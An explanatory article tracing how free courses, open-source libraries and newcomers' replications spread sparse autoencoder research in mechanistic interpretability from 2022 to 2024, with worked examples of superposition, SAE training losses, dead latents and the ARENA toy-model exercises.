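# How courses and open-source tools led newcomers into sparse autoencoder research

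## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which courses and tools are in question?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Between 2023 and 2025, many people entering AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from advanced AI systems, chose SAEs for an early research project. They could use free coding exercises, open-source software and autoencoders that others had already trained. On its page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the MATS fellowship, which pairs new researchers with mentors, lists SAEs first among the research agendas that its fellows helped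 develop.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Models would be much easier to understand if every neuron represented a single feature, meaning one property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

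Some neurons do behave like this, including the curve detectors in certain image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and its activity alone reveals very little about what the model has detected.

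Elhage and colleagues favour a geometric explanation. They suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear to be slightly active too.

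Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often features occur together. If two features each appear in one text in a hundred, independently of each other, both appear in only one text in ten thousand. They therefore seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out some of the faint noise that remains. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in toy models, very small networks trained on synthetic data with known features. The network kept only as many features as it had dimensions when most features were active most of the time, but it kept more when features were sparse, in the simplest case five in two dimensions. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

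### How the autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training settles on the polysemantic neuron.

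So the researchers turned to breaking down the activations of an existing model. This appeals to newcomers because they can start from a published language model without having to train one.

An SAE is a simple and rather weak method of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that express data as sparse sums of learned directions, which together form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to more powerful algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

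The SAE takes an activation vector x and does two things with it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of the result, z, are the latents. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by the latent's value, to give x′, a reconstruction of x. (Published versions differ in detail, and most of them add an offset to the output as well.) Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce this loss:

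loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Whoever trains the SAE chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A high λ leaves few latents active and loses information, while a low λ gives a good reconstruction but leaves so many latents active that they become hard to interpret.

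The columns of W_dec also need a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise training could halve every latent and double every column, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half.

The number of latents, m, is usually much larger than the length of x because of superposition. If a model holds more features than dimensions, a dictionary with one entry per dimension has to merge some of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that older tools such as principal component analysis have this limit because they cannot find more directions than there are dimensions. Thousands of latents ordinarily can't be recovered from a few hundred numbers, because infinitely many combinations fit. Assuming that only a few latents are active at once narrows down the combinations.

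Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. That SAE's two matrices hold about 4.2 million weights in total, which is tiny by the standards of language models. The team used 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the latents sharper.

The penalty has the side effect of shrinking latent values, as an example with one latent shows. Suppose the activation is a single positive number x and the decoder weight is 1, so that the reconstruction equals the latent's value, z. The loss is then (x − z)² + λz. Setting its derivative with respect to z to zero gives −2(x − z) + λ = 0, so z = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value of z is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while an exact copy, z = 1, gives a loss of 0.2. With the same λ, any activation below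 0.1 is reconstructed as zero, since z cannot be negative.

This is shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind define as the systematic underestimation of feature activations. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from Lee Sharkey's group in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, covers the same effect under the name feature suppression.

A second common fault is the dead latent, which stops activating on any input during training. Once ReLU returns zero for every input, the latent's encoder weights receive no gradient that could revive it, and its place in the dictionary is wasted. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

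Both faults are hard to manage because there is no reliable measure of how good an SAE is. Bricken and colleagues looked for one and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers instead use the reconstruction error, the average number of latents active at once, and a substitution test, in which they feed x′ back into the language model in place of x and see how much worse it predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which substituting the output of an SAE with 16 million latents made OpenAI's GPT-4 predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

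People mostly find out what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Much of the literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, calls whatever they find a feature. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now call an entry in the dictionary a "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several different things. A latent is something the SAE has learned. It may closely match a feature, meaning something the language model represents, but it may also cover half of one or mix two together. Outside toy models, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of "feature" and offered three working ones.

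### The courses and the libraries

Callum McDougall founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training course for people who can already program, know some university mathematics and want to do technical AI safety work. The first run had five full-time participants. The second opened in London in May 2023, and the ninth, with about 30 places, was due to start there on 5 October 2026.

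MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a fellowship in Berkeley and London run by the nonprofit MATS Research. It has taken in 631 researchers since late 2021. Fellows, called "scholars" in older documents, typically spend 12 weeks on a research project under an experienced mentor and receive a stipend, housing and a computing budget.

TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and editing a language model's activations while the model runs. Neel Nanda created it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, for researchers without a large company's internal tools. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it.

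Decode Research's *SAELens*, which dates from 2024, is an open-source library for training SAEs, loading pretrained ones and analysing them. Its credited authors are Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin.

These projects involved many of the same people. Nanda mentored Bloom at MATS, and Bloom maintained TransformerLens for a time and then wrote SAELens. In 2023 Bloom also discussed final projects one to one with most of the participants in ARENA's second run, which ARENA held in offices it shared with MATS. The TransformerLens documentation sends beginners to the ARENA exercises. A newcomer could easily find the teaching, the software and people who thought the work worthwhile all at once.

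### Tractability and importance

People may have chosen SAE projects because a beginner could do them or because they thought the projects mattered. A project's tractability is how likely a given person is to get a result from it with the time, skill and computing power they have. A project that suits an engineer at a large laboratory may be out of reach for someone with 12 weeks and one graphics card. A project's importance is how much a successful result would help make AI systems safe, whoever does the project. Nobody can observe this in advance, so people act on their own estimate or that of somebody they trust.

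In ARENA's report on its 2023 run, Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall argued that mechanistic interpretability is tractable because it gives quick feedback, has many open problems, and doesn't require much prior knowledge or computing power. They also attributed part of its popularity with new researchers to the abundance of teaching material, including their own. But they were describing mechanistic interpretability as a whole, shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, so their remarks are at best indirect evidence about SAEs.

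The argument that this work is important depends on what interpretability might eventually make possible. Sharkey and colleagues hope to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and to predict how a system will act in situations that nobody has tested. An SAE project contributes to these goals only if the latents correspond to something real in the model and someone turns that knowledge into a working safeguard. A person could share the goals and still doubt that these steps will happen.

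An SAE project can be both important and within a beginner's reach. The MATS post on feature suppression dealt with a flaw that a beginner could show with a line of calculus, and that matters to anyone who wants an SAE's output to reflect what the model is doing. Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that many important open problems in the field need only a small model and a notebook in the browser. Someone who took up an SAE project after reading that might not know whether they were persuaded by the importance of the problems or by how easy it was to start.

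The two explanations imply different trends over time. If newcomers chose SAE projects because they were easy, the number of projects should have grown as exercises and libraries arrived, and projects should have continued after leading researchers lost confidence in the method. If newcomers chose them because they judged the work important, the number should have fallen along with that confidence, even though the software was still available. Fellowships complicate this test because fellows often work on topics their mentors proposed, so the judgement of importance may have been the mentor's.

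## How did newcomers' replications spread the method before courses taught it?

At the end of December 2022, Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, began publishing a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field and graded each problem by difficulty, from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner who had spent some time learning the basics between a few days and two weeks. Beginners could also attempt B problems, but these would take at least several weeks. C problems could fill a two- or three-month internship, and Nanda advised beginners against starting with them. D problems were ambitious ideas with only a rough plan.

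Nanda graded 20 of the list's 45 superposition problems between A and B–C, so a beginner could attempt at least an easy version of each. Three of the four problems graded A involve changing one detail of Anthropic's toy models. In one, the reader gives every active feature the value 1 instead of a random value between 0 and 1, and sees how the network's solution changes. Nanda told readers that they could get interesting results from small models, or from models someone else had trained, and that such work gives plenty of data and feedback.

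Nanda was less encouraging about toy models. He argued that they were, if anything, harder to work with than real language models, though newcomers tended to assume the reverse. A toy model is simple to analyse, but designing one that keeps the part of the real problem that matters is hard. He had seen several toy projects fail for this reason. He also described mistakenly putting the ReLU function on a toy model's compressed middle layer instead of on its output. The network learned a large positive offset, so that the ReLU never cut anything off, and then cancelled the offset at the output. Nanda recommended starting with real language models and turning to toy models later.

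The list includes the question of whether anyone can identify all the directions in a model that correspond to features, but none of its superposition problems involves training an SAE. The closest ones involve choosing a single feature, such as "is a number", and training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to find the feature's direction. That requires knowing in advance which feature to look for, and Nanda graded it C–D. In July 2024 he added a note saying that he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems, and gave its omission of SAEs as an example of how it was outdated. The list may well have drawn people to superposition, but they must have learned about SAEs elsewhere.

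### A toy experiment with a known answer

The method was already public by then. Earlier in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, had posted an interim report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an SAE finds the features that are really there. A language model's true features are unknown, so they made artificial activations from features they had chosen.

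They began by drawing 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each activation vector by choosing about five features, multiplying each by a random strength between 0 and 1, and adding the results. They made some features more common than others and some likely to appear together, as they expected of features in real text. Then they trained an SAE on about 15 million of these vectors without giving it any information about the true features. Its loss included the usual L1 penalty on the activity of the latents.

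The team didn't know beforehand whether this would work. An SAE could have reconstructed the vectors well from directions that had little to do with the true features. So they needed a score that compares directions and ignores the reconstruction error, and they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the true features and the d's are the directions in the SAE's dictionary. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The formula takes each true feature's cosine with the most similar learned direction and averages these values.

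Suppose the true features are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and the SAE has learned the directions (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). All the vectors have length one, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. The best match for f₁ is (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. The other two features have exact matches, with a cosine of 1. The MMCS is therefore (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.93, regardless of the order of the learned directions.

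Learning extra directions doesn't lower the MMCS. If the SAE also learned the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which isn't the best match for any of the three features, the MMCS would still be 0.93. A second copy of (0, 1) wouldn't change it either. The Conjecture team acknowledged that the MMCS doesn't account for redundant copies and said they would look for a better measure.

On the toy data, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely when the penalty weight was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a lower weight, it could reconstruct the vectors well from the wrong directions. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as true features all worked, although the score fell slowly as they grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a language model has, and it suggested that a researcher could choose a dictionary that was too large.

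The MMCS requires a list of true features, so the team could not use it in the same way on a real model. They proposed three indirect signs instead. The first was dead latents, which appeared in the toy data when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The second was a range of penalties over which the loss barely changed. The third was agreement between a dictionary and larger ones. They reasoned that two SAEs should agree if both had found the true features, since incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways.

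They then tried the same tests on a six-layer language model with 31 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. The results were much less clear. In the layer they treated as typical, even the largest dictionary had no dead latents, the loss had no obvious peak, and dictionaries of different sizes had mostly learned different directions. The dictionaries might have been too small or the training too short, or the features of a real model might not behave like the artificial ones.

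The team very tentatively estimated from the absence of dead latents that the model had more than 100,000 features, although its activation vectors had only 256 dimensions. If that was right, training SAEs for the largest models might cost more than training the models. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because many readers seemed to take it more seriously than the warnings around it.

To save time, the team did not publish code, but they said they were sharing the toy result early so that others could build on it.

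### The replications by Riggs and Cunningham

The company's researchers soon got a better result on a real language model by using a much smaller one. Sharkey's *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) appeared on 30 April. The accompanying slides, *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describe work they had done mainly in January and February. Their new language model's activation vectors had only 16 dimensions between layers and 64 in the layer they studied. They also made the toy data harder, with eight true features per dimension. This time the plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike, and the team suspected they had undertrained the earlier SAEs.

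The team estimated that about 600 of the latents were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides also give labels for a random sample of 31 latents, where the results were more mixed. The team marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both equations and words about the brain.

In June 2023, Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham published *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which replicated the toy-model half of Conjecture's original report. They released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary. According to the accompanying notes, titled *Sparse Coding*, a single command reruns the toy experiments, and the package includes tools for running larger searches on rented computers. Riggs and Cunningham invited anyone with similar interests to contact them, and said they would continue with small language models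 in the lead-up to MATS.

Riggs and Cunningham mention other replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Pierre Peigné, who was at MATS, supplied some of the code that generated their artificial data. He had also found a way to make an SAE learn faster by starting its training from real data points. Robert Huben wrote a plain explanation of the original report with Riggs and Cunningham's help. He noticed that one of the report's plots didn't quite support the argument about agreement between dictionaries, because agreement looked highest for a dictionary half the correct size.

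The toy replication only confirmed a known result, but it was useful because it turned a description of an experiment into code that other people could run and change. About a year later, Riggs was still directing people with new toy experiments to that code.

Two weeks after the toy replication, Riggs and Cunningham reported that they had also repeated the work on a small language model. Their model had six layers and 32-dimensional activation vectors, and it took about nine hours to train on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards sold for gaming. This time they found a flaw in the original loss.

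The Conjecture team had observed that larger dictionaries needed larger penalty weights, so anyone training an SAE had to search for both settings at once. This happened because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents. With a weight of 0.1 and a dictionary of 512 latents, each unit of activity adds 0.1/512, or about 0.0002, to the loss. With 4,096 latents it adds an eighth of that, so the weight has to be eight times larger to have the same effect. Riggs and Cunningham removed the division and found that one weight then worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

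A reader, Charlie Steiner, had suspected this in the comments on the original report. Sharkey confirmed at the time that the team was averaging the penalty, but defended this as the more practical choice. After the replication, he agreed that averaging had been a mistake and had made good settings harder to find.

Riggs and Cunningham also examined the individual similarities that the MMCS averages. When they compared the latents in one dictionary with those in a larger one, the similarities fell into two groups. Some latents had an almost exact counterpart in the larger dictionary. The best matches of the others had cosines of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, about what a simulation by Huben gave for random directions. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a close counterpart. A dictionary of 2,048 had more such latents in total, but they were a minority, and many of the rest were never active. Large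 dictionaries therefore had low average scores even though they contained more of the repeatable latents.

Many of the repeatable latents seemed to have a clear theme, such as letters used as variables in equations. But Riggs and Cunningham had only looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly, and they hadn't yet compared the latents with ordinary neurons. To do this properly, they planned to have a language model label the latents at about 20 cents per query, and they asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for it.

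### The paper of September 2023

The project led to a paper that September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Riggs and Huben were among its authors, and Sharkey supervised. The team trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models that anyone can download. They worked mostly on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, which halved the memory needed.

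The team measured interpretability with an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 describes what a latent responds to, based on five short pieces of text on which the latent is strongly active. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on ten other pieces, half chosen for high activity and half at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

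The team scored 150 SAE latents and 150 directions from each of several other methods, including single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. The latents scored much higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, they did only about as well as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives.

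Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55. Another, which it described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, which means the description was useless for predicting the latent's activity.

A high score doesn't prove that a latent reflects something the language model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained language models and models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Cunningham and colleagues had compared their latents with random directions in a trained model, which can't rule out that part of the score comes from patterns in the text itself.

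Another experiment in the paper is harder to explain away like this, because it changes what the model does. The model had to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The researchers ran it on two versions of the sentence with different names, copied the values of a few latents from the first run into the second, and measured how closely the second run's predictions matched the first's. Copying SAE latents took fewer steps to reach a given level of similarity than copying principal components. The sparser SAEs could not bring the predictions as close, because they had lost more information about the activations. The experiment covered one narrow task, and the researchers chose which latents to copy using 50 example sentences.

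The reconstructions also lost a good deal of the information the language model uses. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so the model's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of 25 equally likely tokens to 40. Outside the residual stream, in the layers made up of neurons, many latents died. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score.

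The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the toy experiment was a good model of the real problem. The Conjecture team had looked for a setting at which the SAE would recover the one correct set of features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no penalty value that stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

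One training run took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card, so a beginner could have run the experiment. A full comparison with other methods needed far more computing, along with support that most beginners don't have. The company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, and OpenAI gave credits for the automated scoring. MATS supported Cunningham, and two charitable funders supported Riggs and Huben.

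The work clearly affected at least one career. The paper appeared at a major machine learning conference the following year (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). By January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) listed Cunningham as an author of the interpretability team's work on training dictionaries.

### Nanda's open copy of Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues released their paper. Anthropic did not get its method from the newcomers. A member of its team had commented on the original Conjecture report that the team was already training autoencoders for the same purpose. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes the report and the paper that followed it as independent work. Sharkey later guessed that his team's report had brought research on superposition forward by between 0.1 and 4 months.

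Anthropic used 8 billion activation vectors, far more than the 5 to 50 million used by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues also did not reset dead latents. However, Anthropic trained its own one-layer language model for the study, so outsiders could read about the latents but could not experiment on them with the same tools.

Later that month, Nanda published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, with training code, the weights of some trained SAEs and a notebook that loads them in a web browser. Nanda was not a newcomer himself, but his release made the experiment available to newcomers. They could skip the steps that required the most computation, including training the language model to which the SAE is applied. In another independent reproduction of the Anthropic paper, training that one-layer model alone took about three days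 on an A100, a graphics card for data centres.

Nanda's SAE worked, but less well than Anthropic's. About 60% of its latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the Anthropic SAE he compared it with, about 7% of latents were this rare and another 4% were dead. He suspected the difference arose because he reset latents to random weights during training, while Anthropic used a more elaborate procedure. Removing the rare latents lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

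Nanda took the first eight latents outside the rare group, and six of them seemed interpretable. Only 40% of the dictionary lay outside the rare group, so if those eight were typical, about 30% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable. Eight latents are too few to show much, and Nanda said he hadn't studied the question rigorously.

Nearly all of the rare latents also had encoder weights that pointed in the same direction, and a second SAE that Nanda trained from a different random start found this direction again. He could not work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, another group of rare latents formed around a different one. A reader suggested that these latents were gradually dying because the sparsity penalty kept pushing them to activate less often, and Nanda found this fairly persuasive. Because he had released the weights, other people could work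 on the puzzle without first training an SAE.

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom, who later wrote SAELens, released SAEs for a better-known model in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Before he sped up training, a run took about 20 hours and might have cost around $10 on a rented graphics card.

### Rebuilding the toy models

Other people went back to the toy models that had started this line of work. One reader found the paper by Elhage and colleagues in the autumn of 2023 and began recreating some of its plots. The following spring he decided to reproduce all of them, and in May 2024 he published the finished code as a companion to the paper. The work took him about two terms, on and off, during which he rewrote the training code a couple of times and tried variations of his own.

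*Watching Superposition Emerge in a Toy Model* reproduces the paper's main results in only about 30 lines of code, using a standard machine learning library. In *Demonstrating Superposition*, a programmer rebuilt the paper's opening figure in C, using only its standard library. He knew Anthropic had already published working code but wanted to work out the mathematics by hand before relying on software that does it automatically. He called this a remedial exercise. All of these projects repeated known results, and their authors did them to learn.

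The same toy model could still yield new results to people with other skills. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) claim to fully describe the algorithm the model learns when there are very many equally important features. Two of them were physicists at Stanford and the third worked independently. Their contribution was mathematical, and rerunning the model would not have produced it.

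Few of these people wrote down why they had chosen the subject. One who did was lukaemon, who began *mission-sae*, a journal about reproducing one of OpenAI's SAE papers, in June 2024. Lukaemon owned one RTX 3090 and was discouraged that the most exciting work on making models more capable needed thousands of graphics cards and access to a leading laboratory. SAEs were simple enough to try on GPT-2 at home, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all recently published papers on them. Lukaemon mentions the limits of the hardware before anything about safety, but also took up SAEs only after the three companies had shown an interest in them.

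## What do learners do in the ARENA exercises?

ARENA's exercises are notebooks that run in a web browser, with explanations and partly written code. Learners fill in the missing functions, run tests on them, and can open a second notebook with full solutions when stuck. This spares them most of the work done by the people who rebuilt the toy models, who had to figure out from a paper what to build and whether they had built it correctly.

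Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote most of the material on superposition and SAEs. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he explains that he first replicates a result and then turns his notebook into exercises. For superposition he started from Anthropic's published notebook, and his earliest exercises were mostly that notebook's code with a few lines removed. Anything that slowed him down during the replication was likely to become a hint. He tries to end each section with a plot or model output, since learners find this more satisfying than passing a test.

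ARENA's repository for the 2023 course lists a replication of Anthropic's superposition results, but nothing on SAEs. McDougall added SAE exercises late that year for ARENA's third run, which was scheduled for January 2024 in London offices ARENA shared with MATS fellows. He also released the exercises separately, as *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, after speaking to Neel Nanda and others in the interpretability streams at MATS. This suggests that people at MATS were already interested in SAEs before the exercises existed. In October 2024, after ARENA's fourth run, McDougall published a much larger version.

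### Five features in two dimensions

The exercises begin with the smallest toy model from the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Its input, x, is a list of five numbers that give the strengths of five features. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it into two numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original five:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of offsets. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane showing the direction the network uses for one feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The learner trains the network on this data and plots the five arrows. If the features are usually present, two arrows end up at right angles and the other three shrink to zero. If the features are rare, the arrows spread out 72° apart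 and their tips form a regular pentagon.

Learners can check by hand that the pentagon works. Each entry of WᵀW measures how much two arrows overlap, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Feature 1's overlaps with features 1 through 5 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, but features 2 and 5 still read 0.309 instead of 0.

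A negative offset can remove this error if the arrows are also a little longer. Let L be the squared length of each arrow. The output for feature 1 should be 1, so L + b = 1. The outputs for its neighbours should be 0, and the offset is just large enough for that when 0.309L + b = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691L = 1, so L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The output is then exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, even though the network stores five features in only two numbers.

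With two features present at once, the same network makes mistakes:

| Features present | WᵀWx | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171, 0.447 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.894, 1.894, −0.724, −2.342, −0.724 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.276, 0.894, 0.276, −0.724, −0.724 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so they reinforce each other and both outputs are too high. Features 1 and 3 point in largely opposite directions, so both vanish from the output, and feature 2, which lies between them, comes out as 0.447 instead of 0. Outputting five zeros would have given a lower error, 2.

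The pentagon's usefulness therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present half the time, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The pentagon's average squared error is then about 1.5, while a network that stores two features at right angles and always outputs 0.5 for the other three has an average error of 0.75. If each feature is present only 1% of the time, the pentagon's average error falls to about 0.0013. The best constant output for the other network's three unstored features is then 0.01, which gives it an average error of about 0.03.

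In real training, the feature strengths vary. With the values above, a feature at strength 0.5 comes out as only 0.276, and anything weaker than 0.309 comes out as zero. The trained weights are therefore a compromise and won't match the calculation exactly, but the learner can still recognise a pentagon.

The later toy exercises change one condition at a time. In one, some features tend to occur together and others to exclude each other. McDougall notes that most features in real models exclude each other to some extent, because any one text contains only a few of them. If features 1 and 3 never occurred together, the worst row in the table would never arise. The learner also gives features different importances, which weight their errors in the loss. As features become more common and the network can no longer represent them all, it usually drops the less important ones first.

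Another exercise asks how much of the space each feature gets. The measure, called dimensionality, is:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the arrow for feature i and ŵᵢ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. A feature whose arrow is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is L times (1 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 + 0.095), or 2.5L. Each feature therefore has a dimensionality of 0.4, and the five add up to 2. Anthropic's notebook did this calculation inside a plotting function. McDougall thought it was worth understanding, so he turned it into an exercise.

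In all of these exercises, McDougall chooses the experiment and specifies which functions to write. The learner practises writing the functions and connecting the resulting plots to the mathematics. Only one part of the 2023 version was open-ended, and its single exercise was to replicate another Anthropic paper on superposition with plenty of guidance.

### Recovering the features with an SAE

The learner next trains an SAE on h, the two numbers in the middle of the toy model, without giving it the five original strengths. If training succeeds, each latent's decoder direction matches one of the five arrows, which the learner can see in a plot.

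An SAE can reconstruct h very well without learning all five features. Suppose four latents have learned features 1 to 4 and the fifth latent is dead. Features 1 and 4 are the neighbours of feature 5. If each decoder direction has length 1, the sum of the two neighbouring directions points exactly along the missing one but has length 0.618. The SAE can therefore reconstruct a vector of length 1 along the missing direction by giving both neighbouring latents a value of 1.618. The reconstruction is perfect, so the missing feature can't be detected from the error alone. But the total activity is 3.24, while a working fifth latent would need only 1.

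The sparsity penalty makes a missing latent show up as a larger error. With a penalty weight of 0.2, a latent that should be 1 shrinks by 0.1. When two neighbours replace the missing latent, the penalty shrinks their combined output much more, leaving an error of about 0.32. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.105.

Resampling uses these differences to reset dead latents to match badly reconstructed inputs. If the code picks inputs with probability proportional to their squared error, a vector with only feature 5 is about ten times as likely to be picked as one with only feature 1. The dead latent then restarts close to the feature that no other latent covers.

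In the last step of the toy exercise, learners write the resampling code, which lets the SAE recover all five features. McDougall found that resampling was the main work in his own replication too. He built a tool to animate the training, partly to check whether his resampling worked. He had to improve the exercise soon after releasing it.

Learners find out how to diagnose a training run that has gone wrong, which is useful for any later SAE project. They also learn that a low reconstruction error isn't enough. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes working through the course alone and plans a follow-up article about how a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 doesn't mean that the SAE is readable.

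Kaieda found that small models like these run fast enough on an ordinary processor. The mathematics caused few problems, and most of the difficulty was in keeping track of array shapes, such as which dimension stood for the position in the text.

### From the toy to a language model

In the last section of the 2023 version, which McDougall adapted from a demonstration notebook by Nanda, learners studied an SAE for a language model. They could find a latent that activates on an opening bracket in code for Django, a framework for building websites, and predicts that the next token is "django". McDougall pointed out that this latent is rarely active but usually right when it is strongly active. A neighbouring latent in the same SAE often pushed the model towards a wrong token.

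In the October 2024 version, McDougall kept the long set of toy-model exercises but now recommended a new, self-contained set to most people. The new set opens with a shorter treatment of the toy model, which he said learners could probably skip if they wanted to go straight to real language models.

In the longest part of the new set, the learner interprets SAEs that other people have trained, loading them with SAELens and running them alongside language models in TransformerLens. The exercises also introduce Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Each latent has a dashboard, which typically shows the texts that activate it most, the distribution of its values and the tokens it makes more likely. The learner rebuilds these components one at a time, which requires running the model on many texts, keeping the highest values with the words around them, and comparing the latent's decoder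 direction with the directions the model uses to predict each token.

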